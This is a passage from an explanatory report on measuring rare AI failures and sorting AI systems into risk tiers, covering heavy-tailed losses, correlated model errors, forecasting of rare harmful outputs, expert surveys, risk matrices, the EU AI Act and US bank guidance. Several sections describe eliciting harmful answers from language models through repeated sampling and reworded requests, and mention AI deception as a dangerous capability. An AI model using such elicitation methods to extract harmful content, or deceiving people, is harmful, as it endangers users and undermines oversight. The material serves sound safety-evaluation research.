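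*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) shows how much a short clean record can miss. AI coding agents wrote programs for the same missile-defense calculation, and 48 programs passed all 200 screening tests. On a million further tests, 21 of the 48 failed at least once. The worst failed 10,469 times, or about 1% of the time. That is below the 1.5% upper bound that the rule of three gives after 200 clean tests, and a program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing the screening.

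The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Even a published failure rate of 0% may include some failures, since four failures in 1,000 tests would round to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that such a figure is hard to interpret without the number of tests and the rounding rule.

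### When a few losses carry most of the harm

To see how severity changes the picture, suppose that losses follow a *Pareto distribution*, a common model for heavy-tailed losses. Measure them in units of the smallest loss, so that the minimum is 1. The chance that a loss exceeds x is then

P(loss > x) = x^(−α)

where α is the *tail exponent*. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 1.2, the calculation goes as follows:

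1. Half of all losses exceed the median m, so m^(−1.2) = 0.5, and m = 2^(1/1.2) ≈ 1.8.
2. Adding up all losses above x, weighted by their probability, gives α/(α − 1) × x^(−(α − 1)). Setting x to 1 includes every loss and gives the mean, 1.2/0.2 = 6.
3. Dividing the harm above x by the mean leaves x^(−(α − 1)). Losses above 100 therefore carry 100^(−0.2) ≈ 40% of the expected harm.
4. The chance that any one loss exceeds 100 is 100^(−1.2) ≈ 0.004, or about 1 in 250.
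5. The chance that none of 50 losses exceeds 100 is 0.996^50 ≈ 82%.

An organization with 50 past incidents would therefore probably never have seen the kind of loss that accounts for 40% of the expected harm. Lowering the exponent only slightly, to 1.1, makes the hidden share much larger:

| | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Mean loss | 6 | 11 |
| Share of expected harm from losses above 100 | 40% | 63% |
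| Chance that 50 incidents include no loss above 100 | 82% | 73% |
| Expected average of the 50 losses if none is above 100 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The last row shows why the record is so little help. The true means are 6 and 11, but two organizations that had not yet had a large loss would calculate averages of about 3.6 and 4.1. Neither could tell from its own data which situation it was in. (An *uplift factor*, a multiplier that allows for harm not yet seen, is one way to correct for such a gap.)

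Estimating the exponent directly doesn't solve the problem. Even if all 50 losses followed the Pareto formula exactly, the standard error would be about 1.2/√50, or 0.17, so the plausible range would run from roughly 0.9 to 1.5. At 1.5, losses above 100 account for only 10% of the expected harm. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so in practice the average loss never stabilizes, because eventually a new loss is large enough to shift it. Real data rarely follow the formula over their whole range, so analysts often use only the largest losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes a standard method that uses roughly the top 1% to 5% of losses, which is two or three at most for an organization with 50 incidents.

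Real losses are limited, since a company has only so many customers and they have only so much money. This limit reduces the share of expected harm that comes from large losses, but the share can remain substantial. If losses are capped at 10,000, those above 100 still account for about 31% of the expected harm with an exponent of 1.2, and 42% with an exponent of 1.1.

### Copies of one model repeat one fault

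The rule of three assumes independent tests, but many tests of an AI system are nearly the same test. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model, using 90 prompts. Had every answer been safe, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 1 in 3,000 if the answers were independent, but 1 in 30 if each prompt always produced the same result, because there would have been only 90 real trials. The correct bound would be somewhere in between, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, but less than its answers to different prompts.

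Correlation also changes how bad a bad month can be. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, an essay written for a student prize, uses a standard formula for the variance of the number of errors:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

An AI that makes 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 1% makes 10 errors on average, whether or not the errors are correlated. The standard deviation is about 3 if the errors are independent, but about 22 if the average correlation between them is just 0.05. In Hatmi's simulation of a company that adopts AI without safeguards, average errors fall by 38% while the worst quarterly losses rise by 56%. Those figures depend on the assumption that in 8% of quarters a crisis coincides with a drop in the AI's reliability, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence of its size.

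Using models from different developers may not protect a company from shared faults, because those models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

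Comparing two models' agreement on wrong answers with random guessing overstates what those two models in particular share, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answers. Across 38 models, pairs still agreed more than expected, but the excess was only about 9% to 17% of the largest possible, and it was smallest for pairs whose writing had the least structure in common. The correction is right for measuring what two particular models share, but the uncorrected figure matters more to a company that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because a mistake that every model makes will get past both.

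Letting several models vote helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong answer often won the vote. In Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues' *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), combining five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs.

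In the missile-defense experiment, voting still reduced the average from 387 failures per million tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. But Ron and colleagues counted 429 test cases on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many programs had made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contained them.

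Shared faults can also affect many organizations at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. An insurer that covers a thousand businesses might therefore have far fewer than a thousand independent risks.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

Engineers sometimes calculate a tiny probability of failure by multiplying several small ones. Suppose three safety filters each miss one harmful answer in 1,000. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same answer only once in a billion. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the filters share a blind spot, so anything that gets past one gets past all three. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

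Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point in general form. A risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe X on the assumption that its argument A is sound. The probability that matters also includes the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

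A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York, which used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers found a flaw in the reasoning. Their corrected limit was even lower, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger, but nobody could have known that in advance.

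If an estimate of one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. For moderate probabilities, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Although no argument is ever certain, Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, because a second, independent argument can shrink the remaining doubt, and because nobody needs to worry about actions with no plausible way of causing a catastrophe, such as dropping a pencil.

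The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is flawed, which is usually a guess. If that chance were one in a million in the example, the total risk would be only two in a billion. The formula therefore can't show that a system is dangerous, but it does show that a very small risk estimate deserves little confidence unless someone has also considered what would happen if the reasoning behind it were wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which a physicist spoke of odds below 1 in 10^40 that a black hole from a different collider would destroy the Earth.

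### Are AI losses really heavy-tailed?

Losses in related fields often have heavier tails than the Pareto example. Chen and Wang cite a study of banks' operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems, as the Wells Fargo error did. The tail exponents in eight lines of business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, which implies an infinite mean in a Pareto model, though the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two. Studies of cyber losses put the exponent at 0.6 to 0.7. But as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges, no dataset can prove that the true mean is infinite, even when such a model fits best.

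*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) identified more than 150 cyber events with several victims in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Events ten times as large were about 5.5 times as rare, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.74. However, the paper measured size by number of victims, not dollars, and a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster, fit about equally well. The paper estimated that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in its data would happen about every 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate was 621 years.

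In theory, too, we should expect losses from AI to be very uneven, because total harm is a product of several factors. If both exposure and detection time vary a hundredfold between incidents, total harm can vary ten-thousandfold even when each failure does the same harm. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, so this reasoning supports a long tail, but not necessarily one as heavy as a Pareto distribution's.

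Direct evidence about AI is thin, because the main databases don't record losses in money. The MIT AI Incident Tracker held 1,498 incidents in June 2026, but it rates severity in ordered categories (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*). Analysts can rank incidents, but they can't tell whether one did ten times or a thousand times as much harm as another. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found a heavy tail in the number of reports per incident, which measures media attention. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models insurance for AI agents, had to use loss sizes from cyberattacks and software failures.

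The databases also have gaps. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) found 20 AI-related trading errors on financial regulators' websites, none of which appeared in any of four well-known AI incident databases. The recorded tail looks too thin if large losses are missing, and too heavy if the missing losses are small ones that nobody bothered to report.

Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting heavier. They estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the largest losses grew, from Air Canada's refund to a solar company's claim that false statements by Google's AI had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They conclude that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody controls the largest risks. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and a few lawsuits are weak evidence of a trend. We would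 also expect the record loss to rise because there are more incidents. With a tail exponent of 1.2, four times as many incidents make the typical largest loss about three times as big, even if the distribution hasn't changed.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends calculating tail losses only where there is a defensible loss distribution, and AI does not yet have one. Otherwise, it suggests working through severe scenarios, such as the failure of a component that many users share. For the hypothetical energy supplier, that might mean all 50,000 daily payment decisions going wrong instead of 1 in 500. At $60 per wrong decision, customers would lose $3 million in one day, compared with $1.2 million over 200 days from the original fault.

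## Can rare AI failures be forecast before release?

A language model's answers are partly random, so the same question can get a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Researchers can often estimate the chance of a harmful answer even if none appeared in testing, and use that estimate to predict what will happen when far more people use the model.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

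In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast rare failures before a model is released. They did the work mostly at Anthropic and on the company's own models. They call the chance that a query produces a particular bad output its *elicitation probability*. This probability is tiny for most queries, but the highest one rises as the model receives more queries, often in a regular pattern.

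To find the pattern, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of that share falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a (a negative number) and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. In a deployment with n queries, the worst score should be about the one that 1 query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the forecast:

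ψ(n) ≈ −(log n + b)/a

In the *Gumbel-tail method*, every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the worst score by the same amount. The method is named after a distribution that describes the largest values in many kinds of random samples.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1-in-100-million chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the score follows a straight line, the number of zeros halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the worst of 10,000 should have a 1-in-100 chance and the worst of 100,000 a 1-in-10 chance. Someone who ran the 1,000 test queries once each would have less than a 1% chance of seeing a bad answer. If the pattern continued, a service that received a million such queries in a day would give about six bad answers.

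Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries, then forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, it was that close 86% of the time.

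The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The 28% of forecasts outside the tenfold range must therefore have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors may not matter in practice, because confusing a chance of one in a trillion with one in a billion would rarely change a decision. In absolute terms, the average error was below two percentage points.

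### Why a bell curve underestimates the danger

The researchers compared their method with a simpler one, which assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve. They call it log-normal, because −log p then has a log-normal distribution. (The dangerous queries are the ones with the *smallest* values of −log p, so the long upper tail of log-normal losses plays no part here.)

The bell curve's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time, so 72% suggests a systematic tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous than overestimating.

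The likely cause is that a bell curve has a thin tail. Far from the center it drops faster and faster, while the Gumbel tail drops at a steady rate. In the example above, 1 in 100,000 queries has a 10% chance of a bad answer. A bell curve through the same first two points would put the figure at about 1 in 500,000, so a reviewer who relied on it would underestimate the number of such queries by a factor of about five.

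The difference was much larger when Jones and colleagues forecast how common dangerous queries would be. The Gumbel-tail method was off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the bell curve by a factor of about 4,500. A small error in the height of the tail produces a large error in the estimate of how often something crosses a fixed threshold.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tail's shape. The researchers fitted the bell curve to every test query but the straight line only to the ten riskiest. Some of the bell curve's error probably comes from including ordinary queries, which may reveal little about the worst ones.

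### When the test set lacks the dangerous queries

The Gumbel-tail method did less well in a later test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it to forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, using real users' prompts that a dataset had labeled toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

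They also identified three sources of error. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, but that score is usually somewhat rarer, which pushes the forecast up. This may be why the forecasts in the original experiments were more often too high than too low. The forecast can be too low by a much larger margin if the tail is heavier than the straight line assumes, or if the test set lacks a rare kind of query that is especially dangerous.

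Developers cannot forecast rare failures from test data, even with more careful statistics, if a model's scores on common prompts have little to do with its scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that misbehaves on one prompt in 100 million. A developer who tried a million prompts would probably never see the problem, but it would come up about a hundred times if users sent ten billion.

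They propose training the model until its worst scores do follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. For one small model on the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically reduced it by a factor of about three. This approach requires retraining the model, which most companies that buy access to one cannot do.

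### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The Gumbel-tail method needs an elicitation probability for each test query, which can take a lot of computation to measure. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. But a model can express the same harmful content in many ways, and estimating their combined probability requires sampling many answers.

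Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a single answer can miss. They gave five small language models 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test, with no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. They compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 random ones:

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
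|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B includes queries for which only one answer in 10,000 was harmful, so it does not mean that most of the model's answers were harmful. But a service with millions of users can easily receive a common question 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe in the single-answer test, although Llama gave harmful answers to noticeably more queries.

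Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and at this scale even a very accurate judge can substantially inflate the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The error rate must have been lower, because the same judge flagged only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B. False alarms therefore probably don't explain most of Llama's 74%, unless the judge made more mistakes on Llama's answers.

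Sampling 10,000 answers to every query costs too much for routine use, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*, a general method for estimating rare events. Researchers sample from a modified version of the system in which the event is more common, then correct for the modification by giving each sample a weight:

weight = chance of this answer from the real model ÷ chance of this answer from the modified model

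Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and the modified model does so 1 time in 10. Among 500 answers from the modified model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of an answer, because the modified model gives harmful answers 1,000 times as often. The estimate for the real model is therefore 0.05 out of 500, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. With 500 answers from the real model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

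In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works well only if the modified model misbehaves in the same ways as the real one, because the estimate will usually leave out any type of harmful answer that the modified model rarely gives. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a closed model cannot use it without the developer's help.

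The chance of a harmful answer depended heavily on how a request was worded. The researchers had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have considered the request safe.

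Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was easier than forecasting a real deployment because they split the rewordings at random, which probably put versions of most original requests in both groups.

### What these forecasts leave out

Both methods assume that the test queries resemble the ones people will send later. But users find new purposes for a system, and attackers change their approach when it fails. Beta tests and records of past use can make the test queries more realistic, but they cannot include uses that nobody has tried.

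The Gumbel-tail forecast also depends on only ten scores, so a few unusual queries can tilt the line. On average, it was off by a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries and about 20 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues checked it only on deployments up to a thousand times as large as the test set. Using 1,000 tests to forecast failures over a billion queries would extend the line a thousand times beyond that range.

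Even a perfect forecast of this kind would supply only the failure rate in the harm formula. Someone must first decide what counts as a failure, and the forecast does not predict what happens after one. An answer that names an ingredient of a poison gas counts the same whether the reader is a curious student or someone planning an attack. People usually have to use judgment to estimate the formula's other terms, such as the loss per failure.

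### What 272 experts expect

In one of the largest attempts to collect such judgments about AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists about 24 types of risk. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025.

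For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, has published the definitions, which cover ten kinds of harm. Two of them are the easiest to compare:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
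| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

A $50 billion loss falls between the top two levels. The researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. This suggests that they wanted experts to add up the losses from many incidents, but they did not state this in the question. An expert who pictured a single event would have given a catastrophe a much lower probability than one who added up five years of fraud losses.

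The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organizations and governments took no new precautions. The highest average estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. With practical, cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

The survey also shows that an average severity score can hide differences in the chance of catastrophic harm. Dangerous capabilities and false information had nearly the same mean severity, 3.49 and 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the experts gave false information only a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm. The scale treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor, although the first step can mean a difference of hundreds of billions of dollars.

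The 95% confidence interval for the group's average of 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes uncertainty in the average, and individual experts differed by much more. They disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. An average can also depend on a few people. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is almost 11%.

A different panel's answers are hard to reconcile with these. In May and June 2026, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Their median estimate was 62% by 2050, but at most 25% by 2031. The MIT survey's figure for dangerous capabilities alone is about as high, although its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher. This may be partly because the MIT survey reported means instead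 of medians and also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy. Even so, organizations could reach very different conclusions depending on which panel's severity estimates they used.

### How accurate have such estimates been?

A forecaster is *well calibrated* if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can yet check this for the MIT survey. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They add that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The best available evidence on calibration comes from earlier forecasts of other things.

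The Covid-19 pandemic tested how well experts estimate severity. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians and other experts how many people in the UK would die of the disease that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The median answer was 30,000, and the official count was 75,346. The experts also answered four questions with ranges that they were 75% sure contained the true answer. Depending on the question, only 36% to 57% of their ranges did.

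The experts did not always err in the same direction. They overestimated the share of infected people worldwide who would die, with a median estimate of 10 in 1,000 against a later estimate of about 4.6. But their errors all reflected too much confidence. Members of the public did considerably worse, with only 8% to 20% giving ranges that contained the answer. Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, so the results may not apply to the scientists who advised the government.

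Pooling the forecasts of several experts can correct some of this overconfidence. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the combined forecasts of American experts for deaths in 2020 ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000 in five surveys. All were below the reported total of 336,802, but the pooled 90% range contained that total every time. The ranges reflected the experts' uncertainty but were wide enough to be hard to plan around, with a lower limit of just 6,000 deaths in the first survey.

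Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI experts in a 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress AI then made on four tests. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave it 9.7%. Predictions for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was close on most tests but 20 percentage points too low on one that measured hacking skills.

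The tournament measured test scores, which are much easier to define and check than harm, so its results don't show that experts are also underestimating the harm from AI. A more capable system can do more damage, but it may also make fewer errors, and people may take more care with it.

The tournament results also showed essentially no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term catastrophic risks. An organization deciding which of its staff to trust could score their predictions of ordinary failures, which happen often enough to check within months. This would reveal who is badly overconfident about routine problems, but a good score would be weak evidence that the same person can judge a disaster nobody has seen.

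## How do current rules sort AI systems into risk tiers, and what do they miss?

Most organizations use a scoring grid or a regulator's list of uses to put each AI system in a risk tier. Few use statistical methods to forecast rare failures.

### The risk matrix

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Whoever rates a risk picks a level on each scale, and the two levels together give a score or a color. In this hypothetical version, the score is one level multiplied by the other:

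| Level | Likelihood in a year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $10 million |

Suppose a company's chatbot is almost certain to cause a $5,000 loss next year. It scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, which multiply to 5. The company's payment system has a 1-in-2,000 chance of a fault that would cost $500 million. It scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, so its score is also 5. The payment system's expected loss is about $250,000, fifty times the chatbot's, even though the two risks have the same score.

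Cox (2008) pointed out in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. In the grid above, a 9% chance of losing $900,000 scores 9, while an 11% chance of losing $110,000 scores 12, even though the first risk costs almost seven times as much on average. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recounts one of Cox's examples, involving fuel leaks and a US military safety standard.

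Cox's most serious objection is that a matrix can do worse than picking at random when risks are either common and mild or rare and severe. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A simple matrix rates a risk "medium" if either number is above 0.5 and "low" if neither is. A risk with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is then "medium", with an expected loss of 0.065. A risk with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 is "low", but its expected loss is 0.14. In this example, every "low" risk has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one.

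Real risks are messier than this example, so it shows only that such a reversal is possible. But AI failures may well follow a similar pattern, with many small errors and a few disasters.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) discusses Cox's conditions for a risk matrix's ratings to agree with the underlying numbers. One condition is that every risk rated "high" should have a larger expected loss than every risk rated "low". Under this condition, nothing in the lowest likelihood row can be rated "high", because that row includes probabilities close to zero, where the expected loss is also close to zero however bad the event would be. An organization that wants its matrix to flag rare disasters therefore has to weight severity more heavily than expected loss does.

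### The EU AI Act, step by step

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly sorts AI by use. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the Commission has never presented a method for calculating it, according to Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A company that offers an AI system in the EU works through five questions:

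1. **Is the use prohibited?** Article 5 bans a short list of practices. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
2. **Is the system part of a regulated product?** AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a toy, or is itself such a product. This applies only if those laws require an outside body to assess the product.
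3. **Does Annex III list the use?** This list covers certain uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit, insurance and emergency services. The Act presumes that these are high-risk.
4. **Does an exemption apply?** Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in human decisions, or do preparatory work. An AI system that profiles individuals can't qualify.
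5. **Does a transparency duty apply?** Article 50 requires, among other things, that people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and monitor the system after release. It imposes none of these requirements on systems outside that tier. Transparency duties can apply to systems inside or outside the high-risk tier. Many summaries describe systems with these duties as a separate "limited risk" tier, but Gasiola and colleagues leave it out because legal scholars dispute whether it is a separate tier.

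The bans have applied since February 2025, but most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the start dates are now December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk, with more than 130 pages of examples, and took comments until 23 June 2026. Under the draft, a system that grades university students is high-risk, but one that grades users of a language-learning app is not. A provider of a general-purpose system can't avoid the high-risk tier with a broad disclaimer. The draft treats several linked AI systems as one if each system's output influences the decision.

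Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act puts severity first. Legislators picked out the uses that could do serious harm, and a low probability of harm can then move a particular system down a tier. This avoids multiplying the severity of a catastrophe by a tiny probability and getting a reassuring number. But it depends on legislators having recognized the dangerous uses in advance.

The exemption also lets providers do what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", which means choosing whichever interpretation of risk gives the lowest tier. Suppose a system causes serious harm in 1 of every 100,000 interactions and handles 500,000 a year. Its provider can truthfully report a 0.001% chance of serious harm per interaction, even though the chance of at least one such harm during the year is over 99%.

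A provider could also collect very little data, observe no harm and put the probability at zero. This would be misleading because, by the rule of three, 100 tests without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

### How US bank regulators define a model

US bank regulators let each bank judge how much its own models matter. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates.

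How closely a bank should oversee a model depends largely on the model's *materiality*, which has two parts. The first is *exposure*, or how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank might measure this by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. (In the harm formula, exposure means the number of people or decisions.) The second is *purpose*. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to record the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

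The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. The new definition does not specify whose finances, so a borrower's loss could arguably count. But the guidance's examples, such as errors in financial statements, mostly concern the bank.

SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to choose suitable controls for these systems. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that regulators haven't said what should replace the old expectations, even though examiners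 will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI.

SR 26-2 is not binding, and regulators expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies also announced plans to request information about banks' use of AI in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

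One part of SR 26-2 advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods, because a single fault could affect several of them at once.

### The OCC's framework for AI

Later in 2026, regulators began to fill the gap for generative and agentic AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, from a recent presidential order, but covers ordinary uses such as customer service and credit decisions.

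The framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees draft documents.

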